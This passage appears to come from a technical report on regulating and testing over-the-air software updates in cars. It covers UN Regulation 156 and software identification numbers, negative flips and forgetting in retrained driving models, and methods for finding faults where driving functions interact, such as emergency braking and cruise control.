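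For the invented camera update, the maker would have to list emergency braking and lane centring among the affected systems. UN Regulation No. 152 covers emergency braking in cars, and No. 79 covers steering. The maker would then decide whether the old braking tests still cover a car whose images arrive 40 milliseconds later. They probably would not, at least until engineers had repeated some of them.

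Regulation 156 lets a manufacturer find interdependencies by tracing, STPA or another method, provided the authority accepts the procedure. VCA describes its assessments as audits of management systems, including interviews, and names ISO 24089, the international standard for software update engineering, as the closest standard. UN guidance, which is not mandatory, also refers to ISO 24089. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) summarises the latest proposal to revise that guidance.

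Under this approach, a maker can follow an approved procedure and still misjudge what an update affects. The regulation requires a process for identifying interdependencies and a record that the update passed its checks, but it does not require an authority to repeat the analysis for each release. If engineers overlook the link between the camera and emergency braking, their paperwork can be complete but wrong. An investigator could still use the records afterwards to find out which systems the maker had considered.

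### When a maker must go back to the authority

If an update does not change any approved characteristic or invalidate its test evidence, the maker records that conclusion and can release the update without a new approval. If it changes an approved characteristic, the maker may need an extension of the existing approval or a new approval. UN regulations cover such changes in their clauses on modified vehicles. Under Regulation 156's clause on changes to the update arrangements, the authority may accept that the modified type still complies with the earlier approval or require another test report. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval.

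An update can be dangerous without affecting an approved characteristic. Regulation 156 requires the maker to assess effects on any system needed for safe operation, even one without its own approval, but this is separate from assessing whether the update affects type approval. If a maker in a type-approval country prepared an update like Jeep's and concluded that the telematics module did not affect any approved system, it could record that conclusion and release the update without an authority examining it first.

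To connect approvals with software, the regulation uses the RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the regulation concerned, so R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to a car's approval under the steering regulation. Kai Frederik Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, illustrated how the number would work for steering:

1. The maker informs approval authorities, in an official communication document, that R79SWIN 0024 is authorised for vehicles already registered.
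2. The owner may receive notice that an approved update is available.
3. The maker updates the vehicle by a secure process, and the registration certificate changes if necessary.
4. At the vehicle's periodic inspection, an examiner can check whether its software is authorised.

For each software identification number (RXSWIN), the maker must keep a register of all the relevant software before and after an update. The register includes version numbers and checksums (short codes calculated from the software that show whether a copy has changed). An examiner must be able to read the RXSWIN through a standard electronic connection, such as the diagnostic port. The original version of the regulation let a maker declare the software versions to the authority instead of storing RXSWINs in the vehicle.

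The RXSWIN has to change only when a software update leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. Two cars could therefore show the same R79SWIN while running different releases, if the maker judged that the differences did not affect the steering approval. The number can help an inspector detect unauthorised software, but an accident investigator would need the full list of software versions.

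### The 01 series of amendments

In November 2025 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that adopts these rules, agreed a revision called the 01 series of amendments. The revision passed by 42 votes to none and updates the provisions on RXSWINs (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*, 2025). An early draft proposed making RXSWINs mandatory and letting countries phase out the registration of new vehicles without them by 2028 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*, 2024).

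The practical effect was still under discussion in 2026. Under the interpretation in a working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a maker that updates registered vehicles must assign an RXSWIN for every UN regulation whose approval it assesses during the update, unless it plans no software updates for the system concerned. In the invented camera update, steering and emergency braking would each need an RXSWIN, even if the maker concluded that only emergency braking required an extension. The paper also proposed dropping the duty to declare every change of software version to the authority. Because makers may have to alter their management systems too, a proposal described by GlobalAutoRegs would require certificates to state which series of the regulation they cover.

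The 01 series had probably entered into force by October 2026. An amendment takes effect unless enough contracting parties object within six months of notification (European Commission, 2025). An amendment to another UN regulation from the same November session entered into force on 4 June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs), and the 01 series was on a similar timetable. A new series is not always compulsory as soon as it enters into force, because UN amendments often include a transition period in which authorities still accept approvals under the old version.

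Regulators have also been working on how to approve new software for old cars. Suppose a maker fits a new camera to cars built in 2026 and wants to send a steering update to cars it sold in 2022 with the old camera. The current approval may describe hardware that the older cars don't have. The World Forum addressed this in November 2025 by revising a general resolution on vehicle construction so that makers can apply for new approvals for software on registered vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands objected that several approvals for one vehicle type could be hard to trace and might conflict with EU law. A proposed solution would separate "live" approvals for new vehicles from "legacy" approvals for those already on the road.

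A further proposal would write rules on software numbers (RXSWIN) and updates into 13 UN regulations, including those on braking, steering and emergency braking. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) includes the minutes of a September 2026 meeting where the responsible working party asked for amendments to that proposal to return in official form at its next session. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), the carmakers' association OICA had doubted in February whether adding RXSWIN rules to every regulation was worthwhile, and warned that this could create circular references between the texts. Its concern has some merit, since Regulation 156 already defines the number. But without matching provisions in the steering or braking rules, an authority has less basis for deciding how a software change affects those approvals.

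### Self-certification and recall in the United States

In the United States, NHTSA does not type-approve cars before sale. Makers certify for themselves that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and they generally need no federal approval for over-the-air updates either. If an update creates a safety defect, a recall follows, as it did for Tesla, Jeep and Volvo.

Federal law also prohibits makers from knowingly disabling equipment that a safety standard requires. In October 2021 no federal standard yet required automatic emergency braking, so this prohibition would probably not have prevented Tesla from switching it off.

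The American system lets a maker correct a fault quickly. Tesla began sending out a corrected release within two days of the faulty one, without waiting for a regulator to examine it. The same system also let the faulty release reach the public without outside review. Type approval can add a review before release, but only if the maker recognises that the update affects its approval. If engineers wrongly believe an update is harmless, the two systems may differ little in practice until drivers start reporting problems.

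### Changes to approved automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function, and No. 171 covers Level 2 driver assistance. Both contain requirements on software updates. The 13-regulation proposal originally included, for both regulations, a duty to meet the 01 series of Regulation 156, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* describes a later paper that would remove that duty. Regulators are also preparing a broader regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185. Its text was still receiving drafting corrections in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

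Japan amended its Road Transport Vehicle Act in 2019 to regulate software changes. From November 2020, a company needed the transport minister's permission to send out software that modified an automated driving device in a way that could stop the car from meeting safety standards. The minister considers both the change itself and the company's ability to manage such changes.

In 2022, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to file their over-the-air updates with the ministry, and to obtain its approval for updates to automated driving at Level 3 or above. A carmaker's classification of a feature as Level 2 or Level 3 can therefore determine whether it needs approval for an update or only has to file it. In February 2025, the ministry and the national market regulator jointly tightened their supervision of updates to connected cars.

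In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company responsible for ensuring that an authorised self-driving vehicle keeps meeting the legal test for driving itself safely. An update that made the vehicle fail the test would put the company in breach of that duty, even if the vehicle had passed when ministers first authorised it. Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Parliament left much of the detail to later regulations, and the government has since set a target of the second half of 2027 for bringing the full scheme into operation.

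## When the update is a retrained model

When engineers change hand-written code, they can compare the two versions line by line and trace what depends on each changed line. They cannot trace the effects of retraining a neural network in this way. A network calculates its output from sensor data using a great many numbers, called weights, and it uses largely the same weights on a motorway as outside a school. Retraining may slightly change almost every weight, and engineers cannot tell from those changes which situations the car will now handle differently.

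Retraining a model to correct its response to one scene can also change its response to others. For example, an invented model adds 0.4 × "low light" to 0.5 × "small object near the lane" and brakes if the total reaches 1. At dusk it fails to brake for a cyclist, so engineers train it on that scene, which raises both weights by 0.1.

| Scene at dusk | Low light | Small object | Score before | Score after |
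| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclist | 1 | 1 | 0.90, drives on | 1.10, brakes |
| Plastic bag | 1 | 0.9 | 0.85, drives on | 1.04, brakes |

The model now brakes for the cyclist, but also for a plastic bag it used to ignore. The bag's score rises by the size of the training step times the overlap between the two scenes, which is 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.9) = 0.19. In a real network, nobody chose or named the features, so engineers cannot list all the scenes that overlap with the one they are repairing.

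*LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at turns, tested fine-tuned versions of a model, meaning versions trained further on new examples. One was trained to recover from being pushed off its path. On 57 simulated turns, the pass rate did not measurably change, but each fine-tuned version ended 6 to 11 of the turns off the road, versus 1 for the comparison model.

### Counting the errors that an update creates

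A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the fraction of test cases that are negative flips.

Suppose engineers test two models on 100,000 scenes, and accuracy rises from 97% to 98%. The old model made 3,000 errors. The new one corrects 1,800 of them but makes 800 new ones, for a total of 2,000. The negative flip rate is small, at 800 ÷ 100,000, or 0.8%, but 40% of the new model's errors are new. Some of them may surprise drivers who have learned to trust the car in those situations.

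Some researchers divide the number of negative flips by only the number of cases that the old model got right, as in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models. In the example, that gives 800 ÷ 97,000, or 0.82%. The two rates differ more when the old model made many errors, so a published rate means little without its denominator. The same study found no signal that reliably predicts which answers will get worse. If that also holds for driving models, engineers have to find negative flips by running both versions on the same cases.

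Yan and colleagues also compare the rate with what it would be if the two models' errors were independent. In that case, 97% of the new model's 2,000 errors, or 1,940, would be on scenes the old model got right. The actual number, 800, is 41% of that.

Negative flips can appear even without new data. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image-recognition network trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy alone was right on half of those, replacing one with the other would create new errors on 5.2% of all images without improving accuracy.

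In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) counted the new errors that appeared when they retrained two research driving planners. They retrained the planners on recordings of real drives, adding one type of situation at a time, and then tested them in simulation. For one planner, PlanTF, they made 12 retraining runs and tested each on 56 scenarios, 32 of which the original version had passed. Across the 672 results, retraining turned 146 passes into failures and 56 failures into passes. The negative flip rate was therefore 22% of all results, or 38% of the cases that the original had passed. These were academic models with a fixed training recipe, so the figures do not show how often a carmaker's updates go wrong.

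An average can hide this turnover. Li and colleagues also compared each run's results just after the planner had learned a type of situation with its results at the end of the run. By the end, PlanTF had lost 116 passes and gained 117. Some of the changes were due to chance, since two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. Engineers therefore need to know how much results vary between two trainings on identical data before they blame new data for a regression.

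### Forgetting

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce errors on its training examples. If those examples contain no roundabouts, nothing in the training preserves the weights that had let the model handle roundabouts. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

The largest drop in performance in *ContinualDrive* followed training on a group of scenes labelled "stationary". The second planner, Diffusion Planner, had scored 0.823 on a driving scale from 0 to 1. After a series of updates that ended with this group, it scored 0.318 and failed 28 of the 48 scenarios it had originally passed. This happened even though the original weights were frozen and only small added layers, or adapters, were trained. When the stationary scenes came earlier in the series, the next update largely undid the damage. Li and colleagues warn that their training method, which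 left out a common way of averaging weights during training, may have contributed to the drop.

Other parts of the driving software also forget earlier training. In *H2C* (2025), a model that forecasts the paths of other road users learned several tasks in turn without safeguards against forgetting, and its miss rate on an earlier task rose by 28.76%. In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model learned by trial and error in a simulator, and training it beyond its best point cut its success rate from 55.09% to 45.12%. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting recent experience and forgetting earlier lessons.

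Rare objects are a particular concern. Some developers start from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text well beyond driving, hoping it will recognise things that seldom appear in driving data. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, found that a driving model called RecogDrive overlooked curbs and rocks that its base model had recognised before fine-tuning. Ordinary tests resemble the training data and can miss such losses, so Mao and colleagues assembled 1,000 unusual scenes. They were also proposing a remedy for forgetting, and they used a language model to judge the answers, but others can easily repeat the basic comparison.

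### When better perception makes the driving worse

A planner can come to depend on the errors of the perception model it trained with. Suppose the old perception model always reports pedestrians as 2 metres closer than they are. The planner learns to start braking at a reported 28 metres, because the true distance is then 30. Engineers now install a perception model that reports distances correctly and leave the planner unchanged. The car still starts braking at a reported 28 metres, but that is now the true distance, so it starts braking 2 metres closer to the pedestrian.

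Retraining the software that uses the improved output may not solve the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) improved a model that estimates depth from two cameras, cutting its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and then retrained the detectors that relied on it. One detector's score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 for cars and from 34.4 to 27.6 for pedestrians, though another design's pedestrian score barely changed on the same measure. The new depth model was more accurate at close range but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. Wu and colleagues tested only pedestrians within 20 metres, but the detector had also trained on distant ones, and those noisy examples had probably harmed its training. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the better depth model helped.

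In an end-to-end system, the perception part of the network may pass the planner a list of internal numbers instead of named objects and distances. Two training runs can arrange those numbers differently to encode the same information. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) retrained a perception model from a new random start, with the same design, sensors and data, and connected it to the existing planner. The new model drew the overhead map of the scene about as accurately as the old one (0.586 against 0.593 on a measure of overlap), but the driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100.

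Li, Xiao and colleagues repaired this in two ways. Retraining the planner brought the score to 99.12, and training a small layer to translate the new numbers into the old arrangement brought it to 98.51. When they also changed the sensors, retraining took 22 hours and reached 97.56, while the translation layer took under an hour and reached 91.19. These results come from one simulated manoeuvre, a right turn and a merge into dense traffic. The layer saves computing time, but the repaired combination is still a new system that needs testing.

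Training a planner on perfect information does not remove its dependence on perception. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025), a driving agent trained with correct perception could not cope when perception was disturbed.

### Limiting new errors and what it costs

The cheapest precaution is to compare the two models by type of situation. Here is one way the invented 100,000 scenes could divide:

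| Situation | Scenes | Old errors | Repaired | Created | New total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorways | 50,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 100 | 400 |
| City streets by day | 30,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| City streets at night | 15,000 | 600 | 270 | 220 | 550 |
| Roadworks | 5,000 | 200 | 30 | 280 | 450 |

Overall accuracy rises from 97% to 98%, but the error rate in roadworks rises from 4% to 9%. Engineers could then examine the 280 new errors and judge how serious each one is, since braking too gently near a cone matters less than failing to see a worker.

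This comparison requires enough scenes of each type and accurate labels. With only 50 roadworks scenes, the same change would mean about two errors before and four or five after, which could easily be due to chance. Li, Mao and colleagues estimated that they needed roughly 60 to 90 scenarios per group to reliably detect a change of 0.05 in the driving score, but they had 8. Their group names, which came from the original dataset, were also unreliable. In five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples were of the type the group was named after.

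Replay reduces forgetting by mixing old training examples with the new ones. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) combines new and original data in a ratio of three to one. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues stored 512 examples from each completed group. With replay, Diffusion Planner ended the series described above at 0.828 instead of 0.318 and failed only one of the scenarios it had originally passed.

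Replay required processing 19% more training examples and additional storage, and it did not fully preserve the planner's earlier performance. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, the planner with replay scored 0.820, against 0.851 for the original. Its average path error rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres in high-speed scenes, which were absent from both the new data and the replayed data. Most of that increase came with the first update, before replay had started, and the missing weight averaging may explain part of it. A team that uses replay should still keep some types of situation out of training and use them only for testing.

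Developers can also penalise new errors during training. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, adds a second term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary error + λ × distance from the old model's output

The distance counts more heavily on examples that the old model got right, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When Yan and colleagues retrained one image classifier with this method, the negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut the flip rate to 1.70% and also reduced overall error, but required about 16 times as many parameters, a serious obstacle in a car with fixed computing hardware. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) avoids the extra parameters by blending the old and new weights into a single model.

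Too strong a penalty for departing from the old model stops the new one from learning what the update was meant to teach. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) added new categories to an image classifier. One version of its method cut negative flips (images the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong) from 9.15% to 6.02%, but raised the error rate over all categories from 32.88% to 34.12%. Another cut them to 6.09% with no loss of overall accuracy. Both versions required training an extra reference model. These results come from photographs with a single correct label. A driving model may have several acceptable paths, so a penalty for departing from the old model's path could also discourage a better one.

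Another approach is to use the new training only where it is needed. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the general model's weights frozen and trains adapters on difficult cases. The system uses several adapters to estimate uncertainty and falls back on the general model when uncertainty is high. This requires extra computation in the car, and the system can still use an adapter's output when it is wrong but the estimated uncertainty is low.

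If new errors remain too serious, the developer can hold the model back. In the invented example, that would leave 1,800 repairable errors uncorrected, so the decision depends on the harm the errors could cause as well as their number. Alternatively, the developer might release the model but exclude roadworks from its permitted operating conditions, provided the car can recognise roadworks and respond safely.

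The release rule also needs the right measurement. Li, Mao and colleagues tried a rule that approved a retrained planner if its proposed paths were closer than the original's to those of recorded human drivers. The rule approved 6 of the 12 PlanTF versions, but all 6 scored worse than the original in simulation, where a planner's choices affect the situations it faces next. None of the 24 retrained planners in their main experiment measurably improved on its original in simulation, so holding back all of them would have been reasonable.

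### If each car learned for itself

Researchers are also studying models that adapt while in use, as an alternative to central retraining. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists "test-time post-training" among the main families of methods. Liu and colleagues object that such methods often do not produce continuous improvement.

In *ContinualDrive*, Diffusion Planner with adapters started from the same model and trained on the same data, but finished at 0.318 in one order and 0.776 in the reverse order. The paper did not test learning inside the car, but the result suggests that two cars that learned from the same situations in different orders could end up with very different driving ability.

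If 100,000 cars each retrained their own model every night, the fleet could go through 36.5 million versions in a year. Testing a sample would give only weak assurance. If engineers picked 300 cars at random and all of them passed, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the fleet would fail. That still allows up to about 1,000 faulty cars, and the result would be out of date when the cars retrained the next night.

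A developer would therefore have to test the learning process as well as the resulting model. Engineers would run the process from many starting points, with training material in different orders and with misleading data. Each car would also need to test its new version against the approved one before using it, keep the approved copy to revert to, and store enough history for an investigator to determine which version was driving on a given day. The check in the car would probably have to include simulation, because worse planners passed a comparison with recorded paths in *ContinualDrive*.

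Developers could limit what the cars learn in several ways:

- Keep the weights close to the approved ones. The survey's general definition of post-training already confines refinement to a set neighbourhood around the original model. But a small change in weights can reverse a decision, as the plastic bag showed, so this limit does not guarantee similar behaviour.
- Let the car learn only one setting within a tested range, such as a following gap between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds. Engineers can test both ends and several points between them.
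- Put a fixed safety check after the learned model, as Waymo does with its centrally trained one. This can block dangerous paths that the check's designers anticipated.
- Freeze the driving model between releases, as Waymo does now.

The European Union's AI Act takes a related approach to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification. But the Act leaves most requirements for cars to type-approval law. Under UN Regulation 156, if the maker had registered a model's weights as part of the approved software and the car then changed its own weights, they might no longer match the checksums in the maker's register.

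Freezing the driving model is the most defensible choice for now. Letting a car learn a preferred following gap within a tested range seems manageable, but letting it retrain its own steering and braking would require proof that every version it could reach is safe. *ContinualDrive* shows how hard it is to prove safety even for one retrained planner in a laboratory.

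## Testing systems together

Change-impact analysis lists the functions that an update may affect. Engineers then have to run those functions together, because each can pass its own tests and still fail in combination with the others. In *Assuring Product Lines of Complex Systems*, a talk on cars with many configurations, Chechik (2025) called safety "notoriously non-compositional", meaning that safe parts do not always make a safe whole.

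### A normal stop that sets off the emergency brakes

Suppose a car with adaptive cruise control approaches stopped traffic at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). When the gap is 30 metres, cruise control starts slowing the car at 2 metres per second squared. A separate function, automatic emergency braking, brakes hard if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) falls below 1.5 seconds.

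From 10 m/s, the car needs 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres to stop, so it stops 5 metres short of the traffic. An update makes the car start braking at 27 metres instead, perhaps because owners complained that it braked too early. The car would still stop 2 metres short, which satisfies the specification for cruise control.

To find the lowest time to collision, let s be the gap in metres that will remain when the car has stopped. At speed v the car still needs v²/4 metres to stop, so the gap at that moment is s + v²/4. Dividing by the speed gives:

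time to collision = s/v + v/4

As the car slows, s/v grows and v/4 shrinks. Their product is always s/4, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at v = 2√s. The lowest time to collision is then √s seconds.

| | Old release | New release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap when braking starts | 30 m | 27 m |
| Time to collision when braking starts | 3.0 s | 2.7 s |
| Gap after stopping under cruise control alone | 5 m | 2 m |
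| Lowest time to collision | √5 = 2.24 s | √2 = 1.41 s |
| Emergency braking, set at 1.5 s | Stays off | Fires |

In the new release, emergency braking activates when the car has slowed to 4 m/s and is 6 metres from the traffic. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within a metre. The passengers get a jolt, and the driver behind has less time to react.

Both functions met their specifications. Cruise control would have stopped the car in time, and emergency braking activated at its threshold. Engineers who tested cruise control with emergency braking switched off would record a smooth stop. The emergency braking software has not changed, so it would still pass its old tests.

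Even a test of both functions together could miss the problem. If the test car's brakes were 5% stronger, slowing it at 2.1 metres per second squared, the lowest time to collision would be 1.74 seconds and emergency braking would stay off. It would also stay off with the original brakes at an approach speed of 9 metres per second, because the lowest time to collision would be 2.60 seconds.

### Choosing which combinations to test

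Engineers might list ten factors that could matter, such as approach speed, road surface, light and the version of each module, and give each three values. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At one minute per test, running them all would take 41 days.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every pair of values instead of every complete combination. Ten factors with three values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, for a total of 405. One test covers 45 of these, so at least nine tests are necessary. Some overlap between tests is unavoidable, and published tables of such test sets, called covering arrays, list a set of 14 tests.

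This works if most faults depend on only one or two factors. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the American standards institute NIST examined failures in medical devices, a browser and a web server in the early 2000s. Most needed only one or two factors, and none needed more than six. None of that software drove a car, however, and the braking fault above depends on three factors. The following four tests cover every pair of values for those factors:

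| Braking starts at | Approach speed | Emergency threshold | Lowest time to collision | Emergency braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 m | 8 m/s | 1.2 s | 3.74 s | Stays off |
| 30 m | 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 2.24 s | Stays off |
| 27 m | 8 m/s | 1.5 s | 3.32 s | Stays off |
| 27 m | 10 m/s | 1.2 s | 1.41 s | Stays off |

All four tests pass and together they cover every pair of values, but none includes the failing combination of 27 metres, 10 m/s and 1.5 seconds. Covering every combination of three values would catch it. For the ten factors, there are 3,240 such combinations, and covering them takes at least 27 tests, in practice more.

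Tests that cover every combination of the listed factors can still miss a fault that depends on an unlisted one. Tesla's false emergency braking in 2021 (recall 21V-846) arose after the car woke from a parking mode. A team that began every test with the car fully awake could run all 59,049 combinations, report complete coverage and still miss such a fault.

Adding the preceding power state as an eleventh factor would triple the number of complete combinations to 177,147. But the number of value pairs would rise only from 405 to 495, and about 15 tests could cover every pair. Testing an extra factor therefore takes little additional work once someone has identified it. Engineers can find factors to add in the impact analysis and in reports of past failures. The factors should cover what happened before the test as well as conditions during it. Volvo's brake failure, for example, appeared only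 after at least 90 seconds of coasting, so a factor for coasting time would have needed a value at least that long.

The car's configuration also belongs on the list, though some combinations of features cannot exist. Chechik gives an example with five driver-assistance features. Hardware monitoring is compulsory, and lane centring requires both lane detection and an alarm system. If all five features were optional, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible configurations, but these rules leave only 10. Test designers need such rules to avoid testing impossible configurations, and need to keep them up to date as over-the-air updates add new ones.

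### Searching for failures in simulation

Testing only fixed values of a quantity that varies continuously, such as a pedestrian's walking speed, can miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow range. Search-based testing starts with varied simulated drives, measures how close each came to a failure, and alters the closest ones to make the next set.

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, looked for these failures in two versions of a driving system from the company IEE. Each version had four functions: adaptive cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking for other obstacles. An integration component decided which function's command reached the brakes, throttle and steering, using different rules in each version.

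Each test specified the starting positions and speeds of the car, a vehicle ahead and a pedestrian, as well as the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign and one of ten levels of fog. The search had a separate target for each pairing of a branch in the integration component (one route through its decision rules) with a safety requirement, such as not hitting a pedestrian. It scored every test against every target:

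| Score | What happened in the simulation |
| --- | --- |
| Above 2 | The integration component did not use the branch |
| Above 1, up to 2 | It used the branch but did not replace the responsible function's command with a less safe one |
| Above 0, up to 1 | It did replace the command with a less safe one, but the car met the requirement |
| 0 | It did so, and the car broke the requirement |

Within each band, a lower score means the test came closer to the next band. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues converted each distance x to x/(x + 1) to put metres and braking force on a common scale. Suppose pedestrian protection requests 30% braking and the integration component sends 50%. The car is braking harder than requested, so the override is not unsafe. The difference is 20 percentage points, which converts to 0.95, and the score is 1.95. If pedestrian protection requests 80% and the component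 sends 40%, the override is unsafe, and the score depends on the distance to the pedestrian. It is 0.80 at 4 metres, 0.50 at 1 metre and 0 in a collision.

The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a varied set of random tests, one for each target.
2. Run them in the simulator and score them.
3. Save any test that scores 0 and remove its target.
4. For each remaining target, keep the test that came closest. Combine and alter the kept tests to make new ones, and run those.

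When a system breaks a requirement during a test, its functions may have interfered with one another, or one of them may be faulty. To find out which, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues reran each failing test with only the responsible function. If that function met the requirement on its own, they counted an interaction failure. Engineers can use the same check however they found the failure.

The researchers compared their scoring with two simpler ones, giving each 20 runs of 12 hours on each system. On average, a run found the following number of interaction failures:

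| What the search aimed for | First system | Second system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using every branch | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Using every branch and breaking requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Using every branch, overriding commands unsafely and breaking requirements | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Every run covered all the branches of the integration component, so a search can achieve full code coverage and still find almost no interaction failures. The three scoring methods did not differ reliably in the first two hours of searching, and the results levelled off after about ten. The whole experiment took 60 days of computing, but a developer could do a single run overnight.

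IEE's engineers reviewed four of the failures, chosen at random. They agreed that all four came from interactions and said they had not known about them. Four is a small sample, but the search found failures that the engineers had missed when they wrote rules to resolve the interactions they knew of.

The method can miss failures for several reasons. It tested models of the functions before anyone had written the final software, and the study excluded failures caused by software architecture, so it would miss a late message between chips or a module that resets. The simulated scenes were also simple, with one vehicle ahead, one pedestrian and one sign. Failures may also exist even if the search finds none.

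The search would probably also miss the invented braking fault, because it scores stronger braking as safer. When emergency braking overrides cruise control, the car brakes harder and does not hit anything, so the test would not count as an unsafe override. To catch it, engineers would need to add a requirement that emergency braking stay off when cruise control would stop the car in time, and reverse the scoring for that requirement so that the search looked for needless braking.

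Few researchers appear to have continued this line of work. According to the review of earlier research in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), most methods test a single automated vehicle, and only a few, including the 2018 study, address interactions between automated components. The 2026 paper's method and two others it discusses look for collisions between several automated vehicles, which tests of a single vehicle miss.

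An update can also affect how vehicles interact, because a fleet may run two releases at once. Suppose cars running the old release give way at a junction to the car on their right, while cars running the new release give way to the car nearest the junction. Two cars running different releases could then both wait or both go, even if each release works well among cars running the same software.

### Deciding which command the brakes follow

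In IEE's system, the integration component chooses between competing commands, a task called arbitration. The simplest method is a fixed order of priority, in which pedestrian protection, for example, always overrides cruise control.

A fixed order of priority does not suit every conflict between systems. Suppose a car is following another towards a traffic light that is about to turn red. The car ahead accelerates through, so cruise control would speed the car up, while sign recognition would brake it. The car should brake if it can stop safely before the light, but otherwise it may be safer to continue. Whether it can stop safely depends on its speed, the weather, the road and the distance to the car behind, so the rule needs conditions as well as an order of priority.

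In the invented braking example, engineers could change the arbitration so that cruise control keeps control of the brakes whenever it can still stop the car in time. At 4 m/s and 6 metres from the traffic, the car needs only 4 metres to stop, so the rule would block the emergency braking. But if the brakes deliver only 1.2 metres per second squared instead of 2 from that point, the car needs 6.7 metres and hits the traffic at about 1.3 m/s. Lowering the emergency threshold to 1.4 seconds would avoid the false activation by 0.01 seconds, but would delay braking in real emergencies. Restoring the 30-metre start for cruise control is the safest of the three options, but it undoes the change that the update was meant to make.

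Arbitration rules quickly become hard to manage. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, studied two industrial systems with the same four functions as before. Each had 204 rules containing a total of 278 conditions. At every time step, the car worked through the rules to choose one function.

In one failure, a car was following a faster one towards a sign with a speed limit of 50. The rule for keeping up with the car ahead came before the rule for obeying the sign, so the car ignored the limit. The repair swapped the two rules and made the sign rule take effect farther from the sign, because the car also had to start slowing earlier.

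The researchers' program, ARIEL, found such repairs automatically:

1. It ran all the tests and noted which rule was in force when each failure occurred.
2. It gave more suspicion to rules involved in severe failures, such as a large breach of a speed limit.
3. It changed a suspicious rule's threshold or comparison, or moved the rule up or down the order.
4. It ran the tests again and kept partial repairs that reduced the severity of the failures.
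5. It repeated this until every test passed.

One system had nine tests, four of which failed, and the other had seven, two of which failed. ARIEL repaired both systems in all 20 runs, taking an average of 5 hours for one and 11 for the other. The best alternative, a random search that could make several changes at a time, fixed every failure in 12 of 20 runs on one system and 5 of 20 on the other, within a 16-hour limit. Simulation took up most of the time, since checking each candidate repair took 20 to 30 minutes.

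When the developers' engineers suggested their own repairs, they almost always added a rule. They agreed that changing the existing rules was better, because each addition makes the list harder to maintain and may introduce another fault. But ARIEL cannot add rules, so it cannot fix a failure caused by a missing rule.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues counted a repair as successful if it passed the same small set of tests they had used to guide it. Passing those tests does not show how the new rules behave in other situations. Changing the order of the rules can affect every rule below the change, so engineers should treat a repair as a new update and search again for interactions.

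Arbitration also cannot fix faults that do not involve competing commands. When the Jeep Wrangler's powertrain processor reset after an update, choosing a different command would not have restored drive power. If two functions act on the wheels through separate systems, such as an electric motor and hydraulic brakes, an arbiter that controls only one of those systems cannot resolve a conflict between the functions.

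### Contracts between modules

Engineers can find some interactions before running a simulation by writing down what each module relies on. An interface contract lists the assumptions a module makes about the rest of the car and the guarantees it gives while those assumptions hold. A program can then check whether one module's guarantees satisfy another's assumptions.

In the braking example, the emergency-braking contract could assume that cruise control keeps the time to collision above 1.5 seconds during a normal stop. If braking starts at 30 metres, cruise control can guarantee 2.24 seconds. If it starts at 27 metres, cruise control can guarantee only 1.41 seconds, so the check fails and engineers learn of the conflict before the update reaches a car. But if the cruise-control contract required only that the car stop without touching the traffic ahead, both releases would pass.

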